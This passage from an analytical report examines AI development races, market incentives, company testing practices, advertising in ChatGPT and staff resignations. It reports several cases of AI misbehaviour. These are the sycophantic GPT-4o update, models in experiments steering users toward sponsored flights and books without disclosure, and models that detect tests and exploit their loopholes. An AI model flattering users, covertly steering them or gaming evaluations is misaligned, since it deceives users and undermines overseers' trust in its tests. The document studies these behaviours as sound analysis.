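Gan took the racing speed as given, at 18 months and a 50% research share, rather than deriving it from the contest, and then calculated how strongly the market must reward a head start for laboratories to choose that share. At that speed, a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 8.3% if every laboratory delays. Impatience and the externality can explain why laboratories turn down reductions of up to 0.75%. The contest must account for the other 7.5%, because nothing else in the model can.

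So the share attributed to the contest is a residual, which includes any other reason laboratories have for spending half of their compute on research. Revenue could be one such reason. In Gan's model, laboratories earn nothing from the 45% of their compute that serves customers. Real developers depend on sales to pay for their next chips, so a developer might stop at 50% to keep earning money from the other half rather than because it fears a catastrophe.

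The results are sensitive to this fitted number. If a head start mattered half as much, the three laboratories would put 8% of their compute into research and take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95% and take under 15 months.

The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an input to the model. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. If the chance were 25%, a common rule would lower it to 3.8%. Removing the contest would then account for 69% of the improvement if done first and 20% if done second. Below about 12%, impatience and the externality would push laboratories past a 50% research share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those estimates don't assume a rush through the takeoff period, and such a rush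 should raise the chance.

The direction of the result is much more robust than its size. Racing remained more dangerous than the common rule when Gan varied the length of the period, the growth of compute and several other assumptions. But the 69 months are not an estimate of how long society should wait, because the common rule in the model maximises the laboratories' joint profit. It leaves out patients who would benefit from earlier medical research and everyone outside the laboratories who would suffer in a catastrophe.

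### When developers would stop racing

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a speed once and keep to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a constant rate g, which is below the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm is ahead, there is a constant or growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Pacing, in this model, means advancing no faster than safety does.

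A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress makes them shrink at a rate β. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, and a racing firm makes g = 0.5 more units of progress per period than a pacing one. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If the hazard from racing is below 0.5, both firms are better off when they both race than when they both pace, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps them pacing forever.

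If a firm's rival will race no matter what the firm does, slowing down means giving up the whole 2 × 0.5 = 1 that the firm's own extra progress would earn. The firm would rather slow down for a while, even alone, only if the hazard is above 1. So when the hazard is above 1, pacing can be an equilibrium but steady racing by both firms can't.

When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, the firms can end up either racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to do the same. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, if a firm with a small lead slows down and its rival never does, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep the race going.

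Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model because the disaster destroys the firms themselves. But many AI harms would leave the developer in business, so it would treat the hazard as low and keep racing, however large the harm to everyone else.

Information now helps the firms cooperate, because a rival that sees a firm speed up can do the same, and this prospect deters cheating. But developers use models internally before they release them. If safety advances at half the developers' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, the firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone reacts. In the middle range, where pacing depends on the threat of a race, pacing breaks down once this delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track what developers have built but not yet released.

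Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can sometimes make things worse, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms whose decisions to stop developing AI are permanent. Development creates a danger that ends when both have stopped. If each firm can immediately detect that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they go. If detection is too slow, they may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms that suspect their rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop or race, and somewhat faster detection can make things worse because a firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. If detection is faster still, stopping works again.

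The heads of two frontier developers have said they are in this position. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Their answers fit the middle range of the model, in which each firm would slow down if the others did. But a chief executive risks little by saying so when no such agreement is on offer.

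*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a critical number of firms in the model, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

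A hypothetical example with two firms shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing ruin, in which case every firm loses 100, whether or not it took part. Otherwise the winner gains 120. A firm that was certain to win would expect 0.4 × 120 − 60 = −12, so even that firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, a firm that stays out expects −60. If it joins with an even chance of winning, it expects 24 − 60 = −36, so it joins. It faces the expected loss of 60 from ruin whether or not it joins, so a larger loss would not deter it. It would stay out only if its joining raised the chance of ruin from 60% to more than 75%.

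Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. Bueno de Mesquita adds there that it may explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in AI, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of them to keep up. He and his colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. If a company can convince its rivals that it will slow down, they should slow down too, and all may end up better off. Gan's laboratories also cut back when one of them makes a large cut, but by much less than a common rule would require.

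The models also lead to different conclusions about whether developers should have less compute. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, they may put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower that chance. A limit on compute could therefore make disaster more likely in a concentrated industry and less likely in a crowded one, and nobody has measured the critical number.

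Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms release AI too early when being first is very profitable, especially if their technologies are similar. But rivalry can also make a firm wait, because it can learn from a rival's experience with a new system and may let the rival take the risk. AI then arrives later than would be best for the firms together.

Much of this depends on whether racing is the best choice no matter what a rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two people who each gain by betraying the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this model, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. That argument is strong in the middle range that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where a rival would slow down if it expected the same in return, but weak when the rival doesn't believe in the danger or can't tell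 whether anyone has slowed down.

### The race as a game for people and language models

A few researchers have had people play a race of this kind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player chose. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

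The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split them if they were level. A winner could also lose everything, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

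These payoffs create a dilemma only in the two riskier groups. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But even in the 90% group, a player whose partner always chooses Safe can expect about 99 units by choosing Unsafe once, which is enough to win the race and carries only a 10% chance of losing the winnings.

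The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and their willingness to take risks, as measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

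The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the analysis excludes each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment therefore suggests that people respond to an opponent's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but it provides only weak evidence that being behind makes them reckless.

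In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later had seven language models play the same game, in races with two to five players, and found that the models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. Models that chose Unsafe equally often overall could respond quite differently to risk, to an opponent's last move or to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect, although most of the formal models predict more danger with more competitors.

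It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed them on it and found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the score or miscalculate its expected winnings. Some models changed their moves when the researchers described the same game in other words or did the arithmetic for them. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players here, and an even poorer one for companies.

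Even the experiment with people provides little direct evidence about companies. Every participant had a rival, so there was no solo group for comparison, and the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. The researchers set the maximum risk but did not control who was behind or what the opponent did, so the patterns in how people played may have other causes. An Unsafe choice lowered the opponent's pay for the round and could make the opponent lose the prize, but only the player who made it risked a setback. The game therefore leaves out the shared disaster that is central to most of the formal models.

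A laboratory game can show whether people tend to match a rival's risks when the rules and payoffs are simple and visible. Companies, however, have to guess how dangerous their systems are and how far along their rivals are, and a decision to release a model involves directors, lawyers, engineers and customers who may want different things. To find out whether falling behind makes a developer less careful, researchers would need records of how long companies tested each model and what they knew about their rivals at the time.

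## How selling AI shapes what is researched and released

Companies' papers, release dates and occasional accounts of what went wrong give some evidence of how they behave under market pressure. This evidence suggests that selling AI affects what they study, what they keep secret, how long they test a model and how the model behaves toward its users. But most of these choices have other possible explanations, and a public developer might well have made some of them too.

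### Research that sells

AI companies work hard on coding, partly because customers pay for it. In early 2025, coding accounted for 37% of the job-related uses of Claude, followed by arts and media at about 10%, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's profile of Amodei. Amodei said that automated coding was probably the fastest-growing part of Anthropic's business. Anthropic found that 79% of the programmers using its coding tool used it to automate tasks rather than to get help with them, which means that much of the research on coding goes into replacing work that employers now pay people to do.

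AI companies would want AI that can program even if they had no customers, because AI research involves so much programming. In a memo to staff, Amodei gave a 70% chance that AI would become indispensable to Anthropic's own technical work during 2025, doubling the company's speed. Sales can explain why companies also turn this ability into products.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews studies finding that AI research, especially research with industry authors, is increasingly concentrated on a few tasks and methods. Profit may be one reason. Another is that large language models work very well, which would attract researchers anywhere.

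AI companies publish a fair amount of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It found 383 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and 795 from six American universities. These made up 15% to 18% of the companies' papers and 12% to 13% of the universities', depending on how one reads the totals.

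The companies wrote mostly about testing models before release and about alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developer intends. They wrote less and less about bias, which university researchers still study. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, false answers, or medical and financial uses.

Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid research that could put off customers or regulators. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that safety and ethics work will always struggle to compete with projects that make money more directly. Alignment has an advantage because a model that does what people ask is easier to sell. But Anthropic also studies how models reach their decisions and whether they could have welfare, and Bloomberg Businessweek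 notes that neither makes money in the near term.

The universities' 6% is hardly higher than the companies' 4%, although universities have no product to protect. They probably do so little of this research because they can't see how people use commercial models. Companies have records of that use, but may not want to publish what they find in them. A public developer would have such records only if many people used its models. It would have less reason than a company to hide the results, although a government agency may not like publicising its failures either.

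Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. A short paper counts as much as one that took a year and thousands of chips. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's safety tests. To compare priorities properly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their compute and staff. The 5% for safety in Gan's model is an assumption.

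Selling AI can also slow research, because serving customers takes up chips that could train the next model. In Gan's model, moving all the chips that serve customers to capability research would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to under 15. A public laboratory with the same chips and no customers could therefore move faster than a company. But customers also pay for a company's next chips, so sales probably speed up research over several years.

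### What companies keep to themselves

Several companies have stopped disclosing the size of their models, but it is harder to tell how many research findings they hold back. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, and by that count OpenAI produced 64 papers in just over five years and Anthropic 62. Both totals are small for companies of their size, but they don't show whether publication has declined.

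*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) analysed 11 years of papers from five leading conferences and found that researchers increasingly shared what others need to repeat their work, although 27% of papers used open data without sharing the code. The analysis covers only published papers, so it can't show how much research companies kept private. The paper suggests, however, that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products as AI has become more profitable.

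Companies usually give safety as the reason for secrecy. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected everyone to realise within a few years that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Others noticed that companies became secretive around the time their models became useful enough to sell.

Commercial and safety motives are hard to distinguish by looking at which models companies release. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek have given away the weights of their models, while Google and OpenAI have released open models alongside the ones they sell. A company that is behind can attract users by giving its model away, and a company that leads has more to lose by doing so. But weaker models are usually less dangerous, so a developer worried only about safety might release the same ones.

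Market pressure can also reduce secrecy. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models that can carry out AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants thought an internal model could speed up its owner's research, but they named the wish to make money from it as one pressure towards release. However, a company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

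Outsiders can, to some extent, examine a model that is on sale. One participant called models that stay inside the company "a big risk factor" because there would be less information about them. A public developer that needed no sales would have no commercial secrets to protect, but it would have less reason to release anything. Such a developer could be more secretive than a company if its government saw AI as a military asset or feared foreign rivals.

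### How long to test a model

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety tests but now gave its testers only days, a story relayed in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The testers also had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which said the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter. One of them called the change "reckless", City AM reported in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

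City AM contrasts this with the six months OpenAI allowed for GPT-4 in 2023. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent those months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements to the model. OpenAI also releases models more often now. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and could hardly have spent six months on each, though some were much smaller changes than GPT-4 had been. But none of this explains why the testers thought they had too little time. Competition with Google, Meta and xAI is a plausible reason.

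Two months before that report, Anthropic had delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, members of the company's safety team warned Amodei in mid-February 2025 that the model might help people make biological weapons. The model was days from release, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to stay up and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them that they wouldn't do a good job that way and should take more time. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

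Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition, but it was short. In April, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, twice the rate of four months earlier. Even if the company had sold nothing for a week in February, it would have lost less than $40 million in revenue, and its older models stayed on sale. The larger risk was probably that rivals would get ahead or investors would become nervous. The case shows that a company under market pressure can stop for a specific warning when its own rules require it, but not that the company would wait for months. Amodei, who told Bloomberg Businessweek, "You can't really fight the market head-on," is also the source of much of this account.

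Companies can also release a model with more safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, after tests could not rule out that their new models would help beginners develop biological weapons. They also warn that testing has become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer may therefore learn less from an extra week of testing than it once did.

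A public developer would not have had an investment round to close that February, and a week's delay would have done it little harm. It might still have faced pressure from a minister who had promised a launch date, or from a foreign programme that seemed to be catching up.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

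After its initial training, a model learns from examples of good answers and then by trial and error. It writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

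A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer's score is a weighted average of two marks, one from the main signal and one from users' ratings. A frank answer gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.4. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. With the same marks, the flattering answer wins whenever the main signal's weight is below 60%.

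OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small group of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions, and liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

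The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold a model back over its behaviour even when users like the model.

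*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, which was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. That explanation doesn't mention revenue or rivals, though a company would have little reason to volunteer such a motive. The commercial explanation is that a business needs people to return, so it pays close attention to what they like. But the error could also have been purely technical. Ratings are easy to collect and usually informative, and researchers don't fully understand how training on them can go wrong. Former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe made that point about thumbs-up data in comments collected in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

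OpenAI discovered the flattery within days because so many people were using the model. Wide use is especially useful for finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 1,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it, whereas a million conversations will contain about 100 cases. This is an advantage of selling AI early, while its faults are still minor enough to correct. But the flattery was not rare, and testers had noticed something odd before the release. OpenAI could probably have found it then with a test for sycophancy.

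A public developer that judged its service by user satisfaction, as many public services do, could have made the same mistake. But it would have had less to lose by ignoring the ratings, because its budget would not depend on whether people preferred another chatbot. The testers' doubts might then have had more influence.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to American adults on the free version or the low-cost Go subscription. As the company explains in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. It promises that ads don't influence answers, that advertisers can't see conversations, and that no ads will appear near subjects such as health or politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

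Annualised revenue from ChatGPT ads reached $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, after a surge on Cyber Monday, the finance chief put it at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether the higher rate will last. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even $3 billion is only about $3 per user a year. OpenAI could raise revenue per user by showing more ads or by making them more persuasive. In October it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT prepares an answer (Schoon, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, 2026).

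*Advertising Will Change AI*, by dfewer, argues that advertisers become a second group of customers, with more money than users, and that developers will start to serve them instead. ChatGPT's answers show little sign of this so far. One system writes the answer and another selects the ad, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust, but has not shown how it measures trust.

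Four outside researchers tested ChatGPT's ads by creating 91 accounts that imitated people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds. They collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations and found that the ads were clearly separate from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Floodlight ran 550 product queries and found that the brand ChatGPT recommended was almost never the one advertising, as Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* reported. Floodlight's evidence is weaker because the company sells advertising services and so has an interest in the market.

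The four researchers also found that accounts in poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income in an account's neighbourhood, the odds of getting an ad fell by 2%, so an extra $20,000 would lower them by about a third. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the advertisers' choices, OpenAI's system or the conversations themselves, so the finding doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. Poorer people are also less likely to pay for a version without ads.

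Experiments show what could happen if a developer did let sponsors influence answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told 23 language models to act as travel assistants and suggested, without insisting, that they favour certain airlines. Each model then chose between a sponsored flight and one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Users may be able to protect themselves if they know that they need to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI.

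Most people probably wouldn't notice a chatbot steering them toward sponsored products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so random choices would have landed on one 20% of the time. People using the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those using a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books. Most participants didn't notice the persuasion, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce its effect. However, choosing a book matters much less than choosing a loan, and OpenAI says ChatGPT does not do what these chatbots did.

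Companies under similar market pressure have made different choices about advertising. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, while Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads elsewhere on its platforms, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic can more easily forgo ad revenue because most of its revenue comes from businesses. Its promise also protects users more than the model's behavior does. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, Claude 4.5 Opus failed 98% of the time to mention that a recommendation was sponsored.

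A public developer could do without advertising if taxpayers covered the cost of a free service. Replacing ChatGPT's ad revenue at the December rate would cost them about $3 billion a year. Without government funding, the developer would have to charge users, limit their use or sell advertising, as some public broadcasters do.

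## When the market rewards caution and spreads power

Some customers will pay for a chatbot that keeps them out of trouble, though advertisers may want one that steers its users. If a travel agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may have to pay a refund or a fine, and it may lose the customer. It will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the developer can earn money by being careful. Engineers who prefer to work for careful companies, and insurers who charge careless ones more, also give developers a reason to be careful. These incentives work best for harms that are common and easy to see.

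### Who pays for a safer chatbot

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms build the model into their products, which lowers their costs but causes accidents such as bad advice or offensive answers. In the basic version, only the firms, not the supplier, bear the cost of these accidents directly.

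The supplier moves first, by deciding how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over the fee for using the model, decides how much further training to do with its own data, and chooses how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit is

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. The firm's own safety data is k, and the supplier's is n. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the supplier's general data is less suited to each firm's work than the firm's own data. A higher β means accidents fall faster as data grows. If β is 1, doubling the total in the brackets halves the accident cost.

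A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Because it counts those sales as a gain and ignores its rivals' losses, it does more safety training than would maximise the firms' joint profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, if β is 1 and five firms sell similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), each firm aims for about 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise joint profit.

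Adding firms can weaken this effect, because each firm then spreads the cost of training over fewer sales. In the same example, each firm aims for 38% less safety data when there are ten firms than when there are two.

The supplier's training, by contrast, helps every firm at once, but the supplier gains only through a higher fee. Suppose a round of training would cost the supplier $3 million and save each of the five firms $1 million. The supplier and the firms together would gain $2 million. But if bargaining lets each firm keep half of its saving, the supplier collects only $2.5 million and loses $500,000, so it doesn't do the training. The firms would be better off offering it more, but each bargains alone, after the supplier has already decided whether to train.

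If ρ is 0.5, a supplier that has half the bargaining power and charges a subscription collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. In the five-firm example, it collects only about an eighth if it charges by use. Charging by use raises a firm's cost of competing, so the firm loses more than the supplier gains.

These fractions apply when the firms also do some safety training. The firms then make up whatever the supplier leaves undone, so the final products are just as safe, but effort is wasted because five firms each do work that the supplier could have done once. The supplier's choice determines how safe the products are only when it does so much that the firms do nothing. Even then, in the five-firm example, it would do less than is best for the firms and their customers together.

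Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the result depends on accidents costing the firms money. The travel agency loses customers when its chatbot gives them bad advice but loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to break into a hospital's network, so it has no reason to pay the supplier to prevent such attacks. Market demand for safety may therefore make chatbots polite and accurate but do little to reduce the dangers that most worry their developers.

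### The race to the top

Developers may also adopt safety practices because their rivals have them. Amodei has long argued that Anthropic can improve the whole industry this way, and he explained how in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join because Anthropic is known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also use safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders judge the whole industry.

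This is plausible, because a company that loses a scarce researcher for lack of a cheap safety practice has a good reason to adopt it. But the evidence comes from the chief executive whose company benefits from the argument, and he doesn't name the practices that spread or say how much they cost. It is probably easier for recruits to persuade a company to publish more safety research than to give up six months of sales.

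Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." In Gan's race model, adding a third laboratory to two others raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To cancel that increase, the newcomer's good example would have to cut the cumulative hazard by about 45% at the same speed. Those figures rest on Gan's assumptions, but any company that joins the race to improve it has to reduce the risk by at least as much as its entry adds. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He now also wants laws to slow the whole industry, which suggests that he doesn't think good examples are enough.

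The best-known evidence for a race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks with a structure similar to Anthropic's. In these frameworks, each company sets out what it will test for and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) points out that the companies may have developed them in parallel, rather than copying one another, because they faced similar pressure from regulators.

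These explanations are hard to separate in the case of a more recent practice. Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has begun working with some evaluators. The White House accord of September then encouraged similar steps across the industry. If OpenAI does the same, it may be following Anthropic, obeying the government or responding to a government that Anthropic persuaded. Practices that no government has asked for would provide better evidence, especially if a rival adopted them soon after losing recruits because it lacked them.

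Dubach suggests comparing how quickly safety practices and new capabilities spread between companies, and thought in May that capabilities were spreading faster. This comparison helps judge whether the industry is becoming safer, but it can't show whether Anthropic helped, because its rivals might have been even less careful without it. Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its safety commitments. Dubach cites a report in Time that Anthropic had replaced its main safety pledge with a non-binding framework, a change that makes it easier for rivals to loosen their own pledges.

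### When staff leave

Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

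Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But he also said the company was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company soon afterwards, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

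Robinson objected mainly to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The same objection applies to market discipline. Customers usually punish a company after something has gone wrong, which works well for minor failures, such as a chatbot insulting a user, but badly for a disaster that nobody can undo.

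On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged everyone who puts safety first to leave the frontier companies. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) argued that safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said each American company claims it must win because only it would use AI morally, and he rejected that claim. Bengio has an interest in the matter because he runs LawZero, a non-profit AI laboratory that is recruiting.

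Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Some people who worry about AI have joined AI companies for related reasons. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the risks of AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he would help design Claude's character. If people like him stayed away, somebody else would do that job.

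The effect of resigning depends largely on who replaces the people who leave. In a company of 1,000 employees, 300 might object to a hasty release. If 100 of them resign and only 20 of their replacements share their concerns, the number of likely objectors falls to 220. The resignations may still be worthwhile if they slow the company's research or alarm the public enough to change the law. People with rare skills can do more to slow research by leaving, while people who are famous or have inside knowledge can do more to alarm the public. Coxon's posts had a huge audience, but it is too early to say whether they changed what either company does.

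Staff can also apply pressure without resigning. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI. Joe Benton did leave Anthropic's safety team, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of companies' AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and complains that the public can't see what happens inside them. Without that information, recruits and customers can hardly reward a company for being careful.

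Coxon's case also shows a limit of Amodei's recruiting mechanism, which relies on recruits being able to choose a company that has a given practice over one that doesn't. Coxon objected to the race itself, and both of his former employers were taking part in it. A researcher who wants to work at the frontier without joining the race has no company to choose, so no company gains recruits by staying out of it.

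### Liability and insurance

Law can make caution profitable by making companies pay for the damage they cause. The hypothetical developer that skipped a month of safety tests, for example, would have run them if it had been liable for the whole $20 billion of damage.

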